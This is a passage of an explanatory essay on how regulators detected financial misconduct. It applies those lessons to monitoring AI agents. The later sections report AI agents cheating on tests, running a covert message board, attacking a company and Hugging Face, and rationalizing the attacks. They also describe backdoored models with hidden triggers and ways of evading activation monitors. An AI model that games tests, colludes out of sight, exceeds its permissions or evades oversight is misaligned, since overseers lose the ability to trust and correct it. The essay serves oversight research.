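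Benston's objection to Barclay's test is serious, but it does not explain the Instinet quotes. A later study also suggests enforcement among dealers. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that about 49 per cent of anonymous quotes on Nasdaq fell on odd price steps, compared with about 12 per cent when a single named dealer set the best price.

### Stock options with convenient dates

An executive stock option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If a company grants options on 100,000 shares when the price is $30 but dates the paperwork three weeks earlier, when the price was $20, the executive starts with a $1 million gain. Such backdating is not in itself illegal if the company discloses it, but many companies hid it from shareholders.

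The screen that eventually exposed backdating used stock prices around the grant date. If grants fall on arbitrary days, the stock should on average do no better or worse than usual just before or after them. In 1997 David Yermack studied 620 grants to chief executives of large US companies between 1992 and 1994. The companies' stocks beat the market by about 2 per cent over the 50 trading days after the grant. Yermack attributed this to boards granting options shortly before good news, which would be favouritism but not false dating.

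In 2005, Erik Lie studied almost 6,000 grants from 1992 to 2002 and found the better explanation, which was that grant dates were being picked afterwards. Prices tended to fall before the grant as well as rise after it. The stronger evidence was that part of both movements came from the stock market as a whole. A chief executive may know that the company is about to announce good results, but only someone picking the date afterwards could know that the whole market had risen.

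Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, then used a change in the law to test for backdating. From 29 August 2002, companies had to report a grant within two business days, which left little time to choose a past date. The rule should have shrunk the price pattern if boards were backdating, but made little difference if they were timing grants around news. The pattern shrank, disappearing completely for grants that companies reported within a day, and it was stronger the longer they took to report.

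The expected value is weaker than it looks because, as Comolli, Jovanovic and colleagues point out, this research assumes that an honest company picks its grant date at random. A board might openly grant options after a price fall because they seem cheap then. That would explain the fall before the date, but not the rise after it or the effect of late reporting.

In March 2006 the Wall Street Journal applied the same idea to individual executives. One had received six grants, all dated just before a sharp rise in the share price, and the newspaper put the odds of this happening by chance at about one in 300 billion. A simpler calculation shows roughly how such odds arise. If a month has 21 trading days, a randomly dated grant has a 1 in 21 chance of falling on the cheapest day, and the chance of six grants in a row doing so is 1/21⁶, or about one in 86 million. Two such grants are much weaker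 evidence, because the chance is one in 441, and among 10,000 honest executives with two grants each, about 23 would look guilty.

The SEC later investigated more than 100 companies. Yermack had published the first warning nine years before the newspaper article, but a plausible, less serious explanation delayed recognition of backdating. The reporting rule had removed much of the opportunity for backdating before most people knew the practice existed.

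### LIBOR and the limits of a negative result

LIBOR was an interest rate that banks and borrowers around the world used to set payments on loans and other contracts. In 2008, 16 large banks each reported daily what they would have to pay to borrow dollars. The organisers set the dollar rate by discarding the four highest and four lowest figures and averaging the other eight. During the financial crisis, a bank that reported high borrowing costs risked looking weak.

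In May 2008, the Wall Street Journal reporters Carrick Mollenkamp and Mark Whitehouse compared these statements with the price of insurance against each bank's default. A bank that investors consider risky should pay more to borrow and cost more to insure. Citigroup's stated rates averaged about 0.87 percentage points lower than the rates the insurance market implied. On one day in March, investors considered the German bank WestLB nearly twice as likely to default as Credit Suisse, but the next morning the two banks reported identical borrowing costs.

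This benchmark was obviously flawed, because default insurance usually covered years rather than the three months of a typical LIBOR loan, and in a panic its price could reflect fear or a shortage of sellers. Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues compared the one-month dollar rate with other short-term interest rates, and individual banks' figures with default insurance prices and the banks' market values. They circulated their results in 2008 and published them in 2012. They found some odd individual figures, but the evidence was inconsistent with material manipulation of the rate.

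In June 2012 Barclays admitted submitting false Libor figures and paid about $450 million to US and British authorities. Managers had kept the bank's stated borrowing costs low during the financial crisis to protect its reputation. From at least 2005, its traders had also asked colleagues to submit figures that would help the traders' own positions.

A screen that compares LIBOR with other rates would have had little chance of catching the traders. If a bank among the middle eight lowers its figure by 0.04 percentage points and stays in the middle, LIBOR falls by 0.04/8, or 0.005 points. That change is worth about $125,000 on a $10 billion position over three months, but it is far too small to see against ordinary daily differences between interest rates. The negative finding about LIBOR as a whole may have been right by its own standard of "material", but it could not rule out small changes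 that made money for traders.

Connan Snider and Thomas Youle (2010) based a more precise screen on how the LIBOR average was calculated. A bank that wants to lower LIBOR gains nothing by going below the fourth-lowest figure, because the organisers will discard its submission anyway. Dishonest figures should therefore cluster around that cutoff more than true borrowing costs would. Snider and Youle found more clustering there than borrowing costs seemed to explain. Their test avoided the weak point of the comparison with default insurance, because it didn't require knowing a bank's true borrowing cost.

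### Hedge funds that rarely lost money

After Bernard Madoff's fraud collapsed in December 2008, his improbably steady returns became the standard example of a warning regulators should have noticed. The SEC's enforcement staff later set up the Aberrational Performance Inquiry, which searched for hedge funds whose reported returns did not fit their stated strategy or other benchmarks. The head of enforcement told Congress in 2011 that the agency was looking for funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3 per cent. That December, it announced cases against three advisory firms and six individuals over alleged misconduct that included false valuations and misstated returns. These cases show that the screen could find fraud, but its precision depends on how many honest funds it also flagged.

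Steady returns are easier to test than high ones, because a fund can't avoid the ups and downs of the assets it owns. Suppose the assets a fund says it holds gain an average of 1 per cent a month, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. If returns follow a normal distribution, the fund should lose money in about 31 per cent of months, or 18 to 19 out of 60. A fund that reports only three losing months is about 4.3 standard deviations below that expected number. The calculation has to use the volatility of the assets, since the fund's reported volatility may also be false.

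Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool (2009) combined the monthly returns of many hedge funds and found far more small gains than small losses, with a sudden jump at zero. Managers who turned slight losses into slight gains would produce this pattern. The jump was absent for funds with easily priced assets and in the three months up to an audit, two cases where misreporting would be harder.

Philippe Jorion and Christopher Schwarz (2014) showed that fees could produce a jump without any dishonesty. Many funds take 20 per cent of gains and nothing from losses, so a gross gain between 0 and 1 per cent becomes a net gain between 0 and 0.8 per cent, while losses are unchanged. The same number of months then falls within a narrower band, which makes small gains 25 per cent more common than they would be without the fee. Fees don't obviously explain why the jump disappears before an audit, so they may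 not be the full explanation. But an analyst who overlooked them would start with the wrong expected distribution and accuse honest managers.

### The VIX dispute

The VIX is an index of how much investors expect the US stock market to move, which the exchange operator Cboe calculates from the prices of S&P 500 options. Contracts on the VIX settle against a special value from an auction of those options on one morning a month. Anyone with a large VIX contract could gain by pushing up the prices of the options in the calculation, much as the simulated manipulator moved a financial benchmark.

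John Griffin and Amin Shams (2018) found that trading jumped at settlement in the options that counted towards the VIX, but not in similar options that didn't. The jump was larger in options with a greater effect on the index. Manipulation should produce this pattern, but honest hedging can produce much the same one. A trader who has balanced a VIX contract with options loses that balance when the contract expires, and may replace the contract by buying the same options in the same proportions. Griffin and Shams tested this explanation, partly by looking at a similar contract with a different settlement method, and concluded that manipulation fitted the evidence better. Cboe rejected their conclusion.

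The courts never resolved whether traders had manipulated the settlement. Dolgopolov's *The Doctrinal Quandary of Manipulative Practices in Securities Markets* cites a 2019 ruling in a lawsuit by investors. The judge accepted that Cboe might have designed a process that was vulnerable to manipulation, but found that the alleged facts did not support the claim that it knew about the flaws at the time. Data on total trading volume can't show well whether traders manipulated the settlement. Records of who placed the orders and what other positions they held would be much more useful, for the same reason that FERC's staff look at a gas seller's financial positions.

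### Why some screens worked better

The Nasdaq and backdating screens were persuasive because honest behaviour could hardly explain the patterns they found. Traders may prefer round numbers, but not so strongly in one place and hardly at all in another. Nobody can reliably choose the day before the whole market rises. In the LIBOR and VIX disputes, it was much harder to establish what honest behaviour would look like, and neither more data nor a larger z-statistic would have helped.

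It also mattered who did the analysis. The NASD had all of Nasdaq's quotes, but it owned the market and dealers dominated its committees. Christie and Schultz had nothing to lose by looking. According to Vanderbilt University's *Even Eighths Seemed Odd*, Christie still marvels that nobody had systematically examined the raw data before two "upstart, untenured faculty members" did. Most of the later specialists had worked for one side. Barclay consulted for the investors who were suing, and the NASD had earlier hired Benston to review the original study, though Benston says nobody outside the university supported the 2007 paper. Their work may still be right, but these ties are a reason to prefer tests that either side can repeat.

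### Screens for agent trajectories

Developers of AI agents could screen trajectories in the same way. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, note that authorities already screen bids for electricity and public contracts. They also warn that harmful collusion between agents can be hard to distinguish from useful cooperation. Developers would therefore do best to start with quantities that can hardly vary when agents behave honestly.

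Traffic between agents that should be isolated is probably the best candidate for a statistical screen, because the expected amount is zero. A developer could search for long random strings, such as file names or keys, that first appear in one agent's output and later in another's input. Two agents will practically never produce the same random string of 20 letters by chance, but the developer would have to exclude strings that both got from the task or from a common download. Similar wording would not be good evidence, since copies of one model often write the same thing independently. A daily search for shared strings might have exposed the OpenAI agents' message board, provided the agents copied such strings from one another's posts.

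The expected number of outside connections is also zero in a test that should have no internet access. The few runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company would hardly have changed any average. But a count of successful outside connections could have raised an alert at the first one, even if nobody had predicted that the model would rationalize such an attack.

Test scores are harder to use, since a high score may just mean that the agent is good. Developers can get a firmer expectation by including impossible tasks, such as exploiting a weakness that they have removed from the program. An agent that doesn't cheat should never pass these, so any pass means that the agent found a way around the task or that the test is faulty. Impossible tasks helped to drive OpenAI's agents to cheat, so developers should run such tests only where an agent can't reach anything that matters. The method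 can also miss agents that cheat cautiously because, like OpenAI's, they expect the scorer to check how they passed.

A comparison like the one between Nasdaq and Instinet may be more widely useful. Some agents copied official repairs from a software project's history. To test for this, a developer could remove only the entries made after the fault appeared, which include the official repair. Suppose an agent passes 350 of 500 repair tasks with the complete history and 250 without those entries. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 3, so z is 6.6. The agent and tasks are the same, and the agent can still use the earlier history for honest research, so few innocent explanations remain. Developers could also rename files, hide the scorer or tell the agent that nobody will check its reasoning, and see whether results change when they shouldn't.

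Effort is a weaker measure. If most successful runs of a task take 40 to 80 steps and one takes 5, the agent may have found an unintended shortcut or a legitimate, faster method. Computing time and the number of files an agent opens vary even more from task to task, so developers should compare runs of the same task by the same model. They can then read the trajectories of the few runs furthest from the rest.

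The hedge fund dispute suggests that scores clustered just above a pass mark could be misread. They could mean that agents are tampering with results, but an honest agent that works until it passes and then stops would produce the same cluster. An analyst would have to compare these scores with those from runs in which the agent did not know the pass mark.

Checking an agent's trajectory against a server's log resembles the newspaper's check on LIBOR. It works better because the log records the event itself, while default insurance was only a rough guide to borrowing costs. Small discrepancies would still deserve attention, since the LIBOR traders made money from changes that weren't visible in the average.

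Finding someone to do the analysis is harder for AI agents than it was for Nasdaq. A developer that advertises its agents' test scores has a reason not to look too closely at how they achieved them, and outsiders can't do what Christie and Schultz did, because most trajectories are private. METR's investigators could study OpenAI's agents only because the company gave them access after the attack. Publishing trajectories would expose users' data, but many of these screens work without the text. Developers could regularly give independent researchers the pass rates, step counts and connection logs for each run, with codes in place of names, so that the researchers could look for patterns the developers hadn't thought to check.

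## Machine-learned anomaly detection

To build a screen, an analyst must work out what honest behaviour should look like. For Nasdaq's missing odd eighths this took little more than arithmetic and a comparison group, but nobody can write down what it should look like in every order book or every agent's run. In machine-learned anomaly detection, a program estimates this from past records and scores each new record by how far it departs from them. The method seems well suited to unknown failure modes because it needs no description of the misconduct, though in published tests on market data the programs usually did much better once researchers showed them examples of it.

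### How an autoencoder scores an order book

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In *Stock Price Manipulation Detection Using Deep Unsupervised Learning*, Leangarun, Tangamchit and Thajchayapong (2021) built one for the Stock Exchange of Thailand. They wanted to catch kinds of manipulation that nobody had described, so they trained it only on trading they believed to be honest.

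The input is ten consecutive snapshots of a stock's order book, each containing 15 numbers. Two are the recent percentage changes in the best bid and the best offer, ten are the volumes waiting at five price levels on each side, and three describe matched and cancelled orders. The researchers rescaled these numbers so that one network could handle both cheap and expensive stocks.

Four layers of the network compress the 150 numbers in a window to eight, and four more layers expand the eight back to 150. During training, the network adjusts its weights to make the rebuilt window as close as possible to the original. The reconstruction error measures how far apart they still are:

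error = (1/T) Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖²

Here xₜ is the original snapshot at step t, x̂ₜ is the rebuilt one, T is the number of snapshots in the window, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences.

A much smaller example shows why manipulation might raise the error. Suppose a snapshot has only two numbers, the volume waiting to buy and the volume waiting to sell, and they are nearly equal on honest days. A network that can keep only one number will learn to keep their average and write it out twice. It rebuilds (2.0, 1.8) as (1.9, 1.9), an error of 0.02. It rebuilds a spoofer's snapshot of (0, 4) as (2, 2), an error of 8. The error rises, even though the network has no description of spoofing, because the network has no room to store an imbalance that was rare in its training data. But it would rebuild (6, 6) perfectly, so an autoencoder can miss extreme activity that preserves the usual relationships.

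The last step is to choose a threshold. Leangarun and colleagues used the highest error on honest trading that they had kept out of training, and counted any window with a higher error as manipulated. They accepted that this would miss small manipulations, because analysts could not use a system that produced too many alerts.

### Peer groups and clusters

An autoencoder compares a record with the past. Peer-group comparison uses similar participants or stocks at the same moment, with a score such as

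score = (x − m) / s

where x is the value for one stock, m is the average for its peers and s is their usual spread around that average. If a stock rises 6 per cent on a day when its peers rise 1 per cent, and s is 1 per cent, the score is 5. If the peers rise 5.5 per cent because of news about the whole industry, the score is only 0.5. An autoencoder trained on calm days might have flagged all of them. Leangarun and colleagues mention a Korean version of this method by Kim and Sohn, which compared daily closing prices and kept updating how much weight each peer received.

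Clustering groups similar records without needing a set of honest records or a list of peers. In k-means, a common method, the program starts with k provisional centres, assigns each record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Analysts can then look at small groups and at records far from any centre. People still have to choose which features to measure and work out what the members of a group have in common.

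### Tests on market data

Real manipulation cases are scarce, so many researchers insert simulated ones into ordinary trading data. Leangarun and colleagues copied an episode on the New York Stock Exchange in which a price jumped 8 per cent in one second and fell back over the next three. They stretched the episode to eight seconds, raised the volume to 20 times the average and inserted it into half of their test data.

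Over 99 per cent of the windows that the autoencoder flagged contained the inserted pattern, but it missed many other windows that did. A generative adversarial network in the same study, in which one network generates order books and another learns to tell them from real ones, caught less than 15 per cent of the manipulations. The lowest overall accuracy was about 56 per cent, while labelling every window as free of manipulation would have scored 50. The high precision also depended on half of the windows containing manipulation, a far higher share than in any real market.

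Leangarun and colleagues then tested the autoencoder on real cases. Of the 47 cases that Thailand's regulator prosecuted between 2004 and 2016, seven involved manipulation through trading, and six of those were usable. The autoencoder found nothing in one of the six stocks. In each of the other five, it gave an unbroken run of warnings lasting at least 51 seconds, while the longest run in any of 16 unmanipulated stocks was 4 seconds. The researchers set the cut-off halfway between, at 27.5 seconds, and reported that the method detected five of the six cases.

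This result is encouraging, but the cut-off was chosen using the same cases it was tested on. All 16 unmanipulated stocks also came from a list of well-governed companies that included none of the manipulated ones, so the network may have learned partly to tell two kinds of company apart. Trading in the manipulated stocks during months without manipulation would have made a better comparison.

The most informative test for unfamiliar schemes used a real order book and frauds that had really happened. DeLise (2023), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection for Finding Fraud in the Futures Market*, studied one month of trading in a futures contract on Montréal's derivatives exchange. The data had 5.2 million order-book updates, of which 293 carried a fraud label. The exchange had been working with a model similar to Deep SVDD, a relative of the autoencoder. In Deep SVDD a network φ turns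 each update x into a point, and training pulls all the points towards a centre c. The anomaly score is the distance that remains:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖

DeLise compared Deep SVDD with a version that also used the labels. Its training objective adds a second term for the known frauds x̃ⱼ:

minimise Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σⱼ 1/‖φ(x̃ⱼ) − c‖²

The new term is large when a known fraud lies close to the centre, so training pushes the frauds outwards. The number η sets how much this matters. (The full formula also divides by the number of records.)

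Without labels, the average fraud scored about one and a half times as high as the average unlabelled update. But when DeLise plotted the results for data outside the training set, the frauds appeared close to the centre of ordinary activity. A few high-scoring frauds may have raised the average, or the two-dimensional plot may have hidden some of the distance. With labels, the results improved in all six trials. But the labelled and tested frauds came from the same contract in the same month, so they may have been very similar. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle a new kind of fraud.

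In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) found a similar gap with simulated spoofing. They inserted false orders at up to five price levels into one day's order books for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. Their best model trained on reconstruction alone found 73 per cent of the spoofing, with a precision of 24 per cent. With some labelled examples and an extra network to process the order book, it found 95 per cent, with a precision of 40 per cent. The labels seem to account for much of the gain. In a separate comparison without the extra network, adding labels raised a combined measure of precision and detection from 0.25 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect.

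Lin and Yang also found that giving the reconstruction-only models more levels of the order book did not help, probably because the extra levels added more noise than signal. A detector with no examples to learn from can't separate the details that matter from the noise.

Models trained entirely on labelled examples can appear to perform even better. Zhang, Guo and Feng (2025), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection in High-Frequency Trading Data*, report 93 per cent accuracy in identifying abnormal events in euro-dollar trading. This figure measures how well a classifier recognises the kinds of event it learned from. *Detecting Spoofing in High Frequency Trading Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2024) trained a classifier in a simulated market, where the researchers knew who had spoofed, and then applied it to real order books from the Euronext exchange. The classifier detected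 spoofing robustly, but even for this known kind of event it was sensitive to details of the training data.

All of these tests also depend on someone's judgement of which trading was honest. Lin and Yang chose data with no reported manipulation, and Leangarun and colleagues acknowledge that the stocks they treated as honest may have contained undetected manipulation, which the network would then have learned to treat as normal.

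### What regulators say they use

Most of the machine learning that regulators have described publicly looks for known patterns. FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022), an interview with two of the people responsible, explains how FINRA moved most of its manipulation surveillance from written rules to neural networks. Staff put a lot of work into turning trading data into charts, reasoning that if a person can see from a chart why trading is suspicious, an image-recognition network can learn to detect it too.

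The network is trained by supervised learning, so it needs many examples of each pattern, such as layering or wash trading, that people have already labelled. Where real examples were scarce, FINRA's data scientists looked for more or constructed them. People review everything the networks flag and improve a network by adding or removing examples. This method can recognise variants that a rigid rule would miss, but someone has to notice a new scheme and collect examples of it before a network can learn to detect it.

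A machine-learned model is also harder to check than a rule. A tester can read a rule and confirm that the code applies it. C.K. Chow, who leads FINRA's data scientists, said that a neural network has no written rules to check, so FINRA had to develop new ways to test and monitor its models.

FINRA's more recent statements are consistent with this. In October 2025 it described AI algorithms that review hundreds of billions of market events a day for possible misconduct, according to Free Writings' *FINRA Advances Regulatory Mission Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Markets Media's *FINRA Taps AI to Stop Mini Manipulation* reports that FINRA expected to add more manipulation patterns to its AI. "Mini manipulation" means moving a share's price to trade its options at a better price, so this too is a known scheme. By then, about 40 per cent of FINRA's employees were using its internal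 chatbot each week, but mainly to summarise, compare and draft documents.

The SEC may be closer to looking for unfamiliar schemes. Identifying potentially manipulative trading was one of the 30 uses of AI it listed for 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* describes an SEC system that searches trading data for unusual patterns and relationships among traders. Suppose five people with no obvious connection all buy shares shortly before each of three takeovers. Software that looks for relationships could group them before anyone knows that they share a source. Insider trading is an old offence, but the analyst would not have had to describe this ring in advance.

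Other agencies have said less about their methods. FedScoop reported that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, told Congress the agency was building AI and automated surveillance tools, while a lawmaker said its staff had shrunk by 20 per cent since the end of fiscal 2024. Selig spoke about the agency's AI again in October 2026 (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). On 4 December, Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communication.

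Neela (2026), in *AIMM-X*, believes that surveillance platforms such as Nasdaq's Smarts detect spoofing and layering with reasonable accuracy, but complains that outsiders can't validate them because the methods and data are proprietary. The IMF notes that much of what finance now calls AI has long existed as statistical modelling, and SONAR's equations are a good example.

No regulator appears to have published a case in which a machine-learned detector found a kind of manipulation that nobody had described before. Regulators have reasons to keep their methods secret, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that this has never happened.

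### Clustering conversations and trajectories

Agent trajectories, unlike market data, are mostly text, so developers can have an AI model summarise them before clustering. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, does this for user conversations. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted. Another program converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. K-means groups the embeddings, and Claude then writes a title and description for each group and sorts the groups under broader headings. Analysts can browse the headings without reading anybody's conversation.

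When Anthropic tested Clio on invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. In real use, it exposed a network of accounts producing spam to mislead search engines. The individual conversations looked harmless, but many accounts used prompts with a similar structure.

Docent, which the non-profit research lab Transluce released in 2025, is designed for studying agents. A researcher can ask a question about a large set of trajectories in plain English, group the answers, and go from a group to the passages its answers are based on.

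What such tools can find depends heavily on the question asked. If OpenAI had asked an AI model to state the goal of each ExploitGym run in July 2026, most of the summaries would have been about exploiting a weakness in a program, and the message board might have been lost in one enormous cluster. A better question would have been what each agent did that its task did not require. OpenAI could also have clustered single actions instead of whole runs. The agents' notes to one another would probably have formed a visible group, which someone could have named without having predicted it.

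Clio protects privacy by dropping groups that contain too few users. This makes sense for studying how the public uses a chatbot, but a rare failure is likely to be in one of the dropped groups. Developers can safely keep small groups when they study their own test runs, provided the runs contain no customer data.

The summaries can also be wrong, because an AI reader may adopt the agent's point of view, as METR's did, or accept its excuses, as Anthropic's monitors did with Mythos 5. If a summary describes a real attack as "published a test package in a simulated registry", the clustering program will group it with harmless exercises. Developers could reduce this risk by summarising the tool calls and their results separately from the agent's reasoning. If the two summaries fall into very different groups, a person should read the run.

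### Unusual activity inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers its neural network computes while producing an output. Mechanistic anomaly detection searches these numbers for signs that the model is producing its output in an unusual way. Researchers can't yet fully explain how large models work internally, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents the method as a way around this problem. The detector only has to flag an unusual process. Researchers can then use interpretability methods to try to explain what that process is computing.

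A standard test case is a model with a hidden trigger. Such a model might write safe code until the prompt contains a certain phrase, then insert security flaws. Researchers have built models that respond to single phrases, combinations of phrases and general topics. A monitor that reads only the output may miss a subtle flaw, but the trigger may also change the model's activations.

One simple detector records the activations a on many trusted inputs, then calculates their average μ and a table Σ of how they vary together. It scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance:

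d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Mahalanobis distance, d, measures distance in units of normal variation and accounts for which activations usually rise and fall together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If both equal 2, d is about 2. If one equals 2 and the other −2, d is about 9, because activations that usually move together have moved in opposite directions, even though each is still only two standard deviations from its average. An autoencoder detects the same kind of departure from usual relationships in an order book.

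Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors using many kinds of internal feature and scoring rule. In earlier work, researchers had made "quirky" models by training them to give systematically wrong answers when a particular name appeared in the prompt. The detectors learned from inputs under one set of conditions and had to flag inputs from a substantially different set. Some detectors separated the two sets very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be useful where little is at stake, and that high-stakes use will probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

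If a different detector works best for each problem, a developer can't choose the best one for a failure mode that is still unknown. Running all of them would help, but each extra detector adds its own false positives.

Anomaly detection is harder against a deliberate opponent. Many of these methods assume that an unusual process leaves a detectable pattern in the activations, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* cites research in which adversaries disguised that pattern. Market manipulators also have an incentive to make their trading look ordinary, though they usually can't test it against the exchange's detector. Someone who can train or modify the AI model may be able to keep adjusting it against a copy of the detector until it is no longer flagged.

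### When the harmful behaviour is the normal one

Most unusual activity is harmless. A stock may trade strangely because of a takeover rumour or a clumsy large order, and an agent may behave strangely because a website is down or a user made an odd request. DeLise calls the link between anomaly and fraud "a loose specification" and warns that a high anomaly score alone is not evidence of a crime.

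The opposite error is more dangerous because it produces no alerts. An autoencoder trained on Nasdaq quotes from 1991 would have learned to reconstruct even-eighth quotes almost perfectly, because dealers in most of the leading stocks avoided odd eighths. It would have flagged any dealer who broke the convention to offer investors a better price. Peer comparison would have failed in the same way.

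In 2003 the SEC found that about half of the largest US fund companies had let favoured clients trade rapidly in and out of their funds at other investors' expense. A fund company that compared itself with its competitors might reasonably have concluded that it was doing nothing unusual. Dou and colleagues' simulated speculators would also pass a peer comparison, because they all trade too cautiously in the same way.

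Peer comparison is likely to be even less reliable for AI agents. Traders at different firms have different bosses and habits, but copies of one model share any fault from its training. A detector that compares the copies with one another will treat that fault as normal, however many copies it examines.

The attack on Hugging Face came close to this. The great majority of the message board's established users took part, so the anomalies were the few that did not, presumably including some that refused because the attack was wrong. Hugging Face's own anomaly detection picked up the intrusion because its baseline was ordinary activity on the company's servers, where an attack by hundreds of agents was very unusual.

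The comparison group therefore matters more than the algorithm. A developer could compare a new model's runs with those of an older model, a competitor's model or people doing the same tasks. It could also compare the model's runs across settings, such as with and without access to other agents. None of these comparisons is safe to rely on alone. Two different OpenAI models took part in the attack, and an older model's faults may have passed to a newer one through shared training data.

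Normal behaviour also changes over time. Leangarun and colleagues advise retraining a detector when new data differ significantly from the old. This is necessary because a detector trained in a calm market will produce far too many alerts in a volatile one. But if the change is that more traders are adopting a harmful practice, the retrained detector will treat that practice as normal. Similarly, if a developer releases a new model and retrains its detector on that model's first month of trajectories, the detector may treat any harmful behaviour common in them as normal. It would be safer to keep the old detector as well and have someone read a sample of the trajectories that only one of the two detectors flags.

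### Scores that order the queue

Defenders of anomaly detection reply that people use the score only to decide what to look at first. Neela calls this "triage rather than accusation". His system, AIMM-X, searches daily data for periods in which a stock's returns, its volatility and public attention to it all depart from their usual levels. It found 233 such periods in 24 stocks during 2024 and ranked them for human review. Each score breaks down into six factors, so the reviewer can see what raised it. Neela does not know how many of the 233 involved manipulation, because there was no list of true cases to compare them with.

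The reply is convincing for harmless anomalies. A false positive at the top of a queue takes some of a reviewer's time, and nobody has to be punished or shut down because of it. The detector also doesn't have to be very good to be worth using. Suppose 20 of 40,000 trajectories contain a serious problem and reviewers can read 200. If they choose the 200 at random, they will find one of the 20 only about one time in ten. If a detector puts half of the 20 among its top 2,000 scores, and reviewers read 200 of those at random, they should find one on average.

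Leangarun and colleagues also point out that analysts can add a newly confirmed kind of manipulation to their list of fixed patterns, so the anomaly detector only has to find it once.

Ranking trajectories by anomaly score does not help reviewers find harmful behaviour that is common. A fault shared by every copy of a model will look typical, so it will be at the bottom of the queue, where nobody will read it. Developers should therefore reserve part of the reviewers' time for trajectories with low scores, including some from the centre of the largest clusters. Reviewers need to judge whether the behaviour in these trajectories is acceptable, since the detector has already found it typical.

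## Tips, insiders, researchers and the press

A detector can rank only the records it receives, and the evidence that explains a scheme is often elsewhere, such as in a private agreement or a conversation between colleagues. Professors found that odd-eighth quotes were missing on Nasdaq, newspapers publicised backdating and the doubts about LIBOR, and an anonymous analyst seems to have led the CFTC to Sarao. In 2003 an informant exposed secret deals that about half of the largest US mutual fund companies had made with favoured customers. The SEC, which supervised these companies, had never looked for such deals.

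### The mutual fund market-timing scandal

A mutual fund pools investors' money and usually prices its shares once a day, at 4 p.m. New York time. If the fund owns Japanese shares, the latest Tokyo prices are about 14 hours old by then. After a strong day in New York, Japanese shares will probably rise when Tokyo reopens, but the fund is selling its own shares at a price based on the old Tokyo prices. In one form of market timing, a trader buys the fund's shares that afternoon and sells them the next day.

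The trader's profit comes from the fund's other investors. Suppose they hold 10 million fund shares worth $10 each, and a trader buys another million for $10 million. The fund's Japanese shares gain 2 per cent overnight, or $2 million. The fund now has $112 million and 11 million shares, so each is worth $10.18. The trader gains about $182,000 that would otherwise have gone to the other investors.

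Market timing is not illegal in itself, but many funds stated in their prospectuses that customers could make only a few trades a year. *Mutual Fund Trading Abuses* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes how some of the firms that manage the funds, called investment advisers, broke these limits. They secretly let favoured customers, including hedge funds, trade hundreds of times a year. In return, the customers often left other money with the adviser, which earned fees on it.

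In most of the 11 cases GAO reviewed, the companies' own compliance staff, who check that a firm keeps to the rules, had found evidence of the arrangements, in some cases as early as 1998. They could stop ordinary customers from trading too often, but other officials overruled them for favoured customers. Some kept separate lists of customers who were allowed to exceed the limits. At one company, the compliance officer told the chief executive in January 2003 that the firm was a "timer-friendly complex". Because these employees had no power to stop the practice, the detection lag continued for up to five years.

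Researchers had also published warnings. GAO's *SEC Mutual Fund Oversight* (2005) cites a 2002 study by Eric Zitzewitz, which estimated that market timing cost investors in certain funds about $5 billion a year. He suspected that some advisers tolerated it because they benefited. SEC staff had written to the industry in 1999, 2001 and 2002 about "fair value" pricing, in which a fund replaces an old price with an estimate of the current one. In the example above, the trader would have gained nothing if the fund had priced its shares at $10.20.

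### Why the SEC did not look

SEC staff gave GAO three reasons for never having examined funds for market timing before September 2003. The practice was legal in itself, so staff spent their limited time on areas that seemed riskier, such as how managers chose and priced investments. They also believed that companies would control frequent trading because it lowered returns, which drives customers away. Finally, company officials had told examiners that their companies had appointed "market timing police".

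The belief about incentives was probably the most serious mistake, because an adviser's interests differ from those of its fund. If an adviser charges 1 per cent a year and a favoured customer leaves $20 million with it in exchange for the right to trade, the adviser earns an extra $200,000 a year. If the trading costs the fund's investors $2 million, the adviser's annual fee falls by only $20,000. The adviser may lose some customers later, but the deal can still look attractive to it.

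Examiners who had interviewed the funds' "market timing police", or compared a sample of trades with the limits in the prospectus, might have discovered the exceptions. Such a comparison would easily reveal a customer who made 300 trades in a fund that allowed four. In its guidance, the SEC generally told examiners to request only a sample of a company's internal audit reports. SEC staff argued that asking for all of them would discourage companies from having effective audit departments. GAO doubted this and noted that other financial regulators routinely used such reports, but it accepted that the SEC was short of staff and that no examiner can anticipate every new fraud.

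In early 2003 an insider at a Boston fund company gave the SEC's local office documents suggesting that managers had failed to control widespread market timing. The office concluded that the allegations did not describe a violation of federal law and took no action. The insider then went to the Massachusetts securities regulator, which eventually settled charges against the company. SEC staff defended their decision by pointing out that the agency never brought a case over those allegations. But the tip was also useful as evidence against the staff's belief that companies had market timing under control.

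That summer a hedge fund insider tipped off the New York attorney general's office, which investigated and made the abuses public in September. The SEC then surveyed the 80 largest fund companies, and by November it estimated that half had undisclosed arrangements. By February 2005 it had settled 14 cases against advisers, with penalties averaging $56 million.

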